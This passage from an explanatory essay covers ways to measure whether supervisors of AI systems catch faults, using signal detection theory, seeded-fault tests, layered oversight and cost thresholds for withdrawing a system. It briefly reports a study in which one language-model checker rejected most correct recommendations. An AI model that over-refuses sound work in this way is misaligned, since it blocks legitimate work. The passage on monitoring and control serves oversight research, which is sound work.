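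### Ability and willingness

A supervisor who refused everything would catch every seeded fault, so an organisation also needs to know the share of sound cases in which the supervisor wrongly intervenes. Airports often lack this figure. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate it because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons, such as oversized bottles of liquid, and the system recorded only the total number of rejected bags.

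Signal detection theory combines the two rates to separate a person's ability to tell faulty cases from sound ones from their willingness to intervene. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. If *H* is the share of faulty cases that a supervisor stops and *F* is the share of sound cases that they stop, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

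The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The sensitivity *d′* measures how well the supervisor can tell the cases apart, and is zero if they can't. This differs from the detector's sensitivity, which is a percentage. The criterion *c* measures how much evidence the supervisor wants before intervening, so a low or negative value means they intervene readily.

Suppose two supervisors each judge a day's 209 alerts, nine of them real:

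| | Cautious supervisor | Permissive supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases stopped | 89% | 54% |
| Sound cases stopped | 30% | 5% |
| Correct decisions overall | 71% | 93% |
| Ability, *d′* | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Criterion, *c* | −0.35 | 0.77 |

The permissive supervisor makes far fewer mistakes, but only because most alerts are false. Both supervisors are equally good at telling the cases apart, and which one the owner should prefer depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a wrong refusal. More training in pharmacy wouldn't solve the permissive supervisor's problem. The owner should check whether the supervisor is blamed for false stops, or whether faults are so rare that the supervisor has stopped expecting any. If the supervisor were poor at telling the cases apart (a low *d′*), better training or a better display would make more sense.

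The same calculation helps to interpret the experiment by Hossain and colleagues on four approval screens. The published rates imply that people were better at telling the requests apart with the screen organised by consequence than with the short description (*d′* rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), and were also more willing to refuse (*c* fell from about 0.8 to 0.2).

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured both ability and criterion in 290 people who judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The recommendations shifted people's criterion, making them readier to say that the theme was present, but had no significant effect on their ability or overall accuracy, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the shift. People who knew more about the task were better at it,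 but their criterion was no different. The participants were solving word puzzles rather than looking for an AI system's faults, so the experiment doesn't show how recommendations affect a supervisor's catch rate.

Owners should test automated overseers in the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five language models checked restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements. Half the recommendations broke one requirement, and the evidence was always visible. Together the models caught more than 99% of the errors. But one model also rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when they came with no account of how the assistant had checked them, and 96% when they came with a detailed account of its supposed checks. The account made little difference to the two most advanced models. An owner who measured only the share of errors caught could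 have chosen a checker that rejects almost everything.

### Frameworks for evaluating oversight

Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework includes a template on which an organisation records who monitors a system, what they can see and how they can intervene. The researchers tried it in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, completing the template showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave the job to the other. A completed template describes the arrangements but doesn't measure how well they work.

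The framework can also help show why a supervisor missed a seeded fault. The information may not have been on the screen, or the supervisor may have overlooked or misread it. Or they may have understood the danger but lacked the authority, skill or practical means to act. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a catch rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

In their seminar report, Langer and colleagues propose measuring whether people detect and override errors, whether they follow the agreed procedures, and how the system performs over the long term. They also suggest comparing oversight designs. But testing is expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum) describes a choice between simple checklists that may be ineffective and experiments in the many different settings where people oversee AI. Seeding faults is a cheaper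 experiment because it uses the supervisors and software already in place.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, doubts that requiring human oversight is a good safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because putting a person nominally in charge makes a flawed system look acceptable and lets the agency blame that person when the system fails.

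EDPS reports that IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in some cases. Its providers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system. EDPS adds that an organisation which expects people to catch errors may test its system less thoroughly before using it.

The evidence for the first half of Green's argument is strong where people approve many routine actions, as the coding testers did, but weaker where they have time, relevant information and few cases. His claim about legitimacy is harder to test because nobody can observe which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised human oversight.

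An organisation can design its oversight to allow for supervisors who sometimes fail. Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight in which one person corrects individual outputs, developers watch for trends, and a compliance officer can require changes. An organisation can also make supervisors record their reasons and let an outside body reopen their decisions. Extra layers help less than they appear to if they all depend on the same data. For example, an auditor who reads only the detector's alerts will not see the problems it missed.

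Green proposes requiring evidence before deployment. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. In the running example, the owner could run the system without letting its decisions take effect, while the intended supervisors handled alerts and seeded faults at the normal pace. People in a short trial are fresh and know that somebody is watching them, so the owner would have to repeat the test after the launch. The owner would also have to repeat it every time the system changed substantially.

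### When to replace, combine or withdraw

Before seeing the results, the owner should decide which ones would lead to a change. Otherwise, the owner will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

An automated check should replace human review of individual decisions if it catches more faults on the same cases, wrongly blocks acceptably few sound ones, and misses few faults that people would have caught. Anthropic's classifier met these conditions, since testers stopped only about 5% of the dangerous commands it missed. Someone still needs the authority to halt the system, and the owner should keep seeding faults to test the automated check, because it can also get worse.

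Combining human review with an automated check makes sense when people catch enough of the faults that the check misses. Their overall catch rate is a poor guide to this. Suppose the check catches 90% of all faults and people catch 60%. If their misses are unrelated, people will also catch 60% of the faults the check misses, and the two together will catch 96%. But if those faults are also hard for people, who catch only 20% of them, the total is 92%. The organisation therefore has to test people on faults that the check has missed.

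The system should be withdrawn, or restricted to the decisions where supervision works, if the remaining harm exceeds the benefit. With *n* faults a day, a share *k* of them stopped, a cost *H* for each fault that gets through and a daily benefit *G* after paying for supervision, running the system is worthwhile only if

$$n\,(1-k)\,H < G$$

Suppose the system saves $15,000 a day and each unstopped fault costs $20,000. With ten faults a day, the owner has to stop more than 92.5% of them to come out ahead. The detector finds only 90%, so the system would lose money even if supervisors stopped every fault it found. The owner should suspend the system until there is a better detector or there are fewer faults.

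The owner should set *k* to the lowest catch rate consistent with the tests, not the average. The true rate may be even lower if seeded faults are easier to spot than real ones, as they seem to be at airports. An owner who can't test the supervision has no basis for claiming that it makes the system safe.
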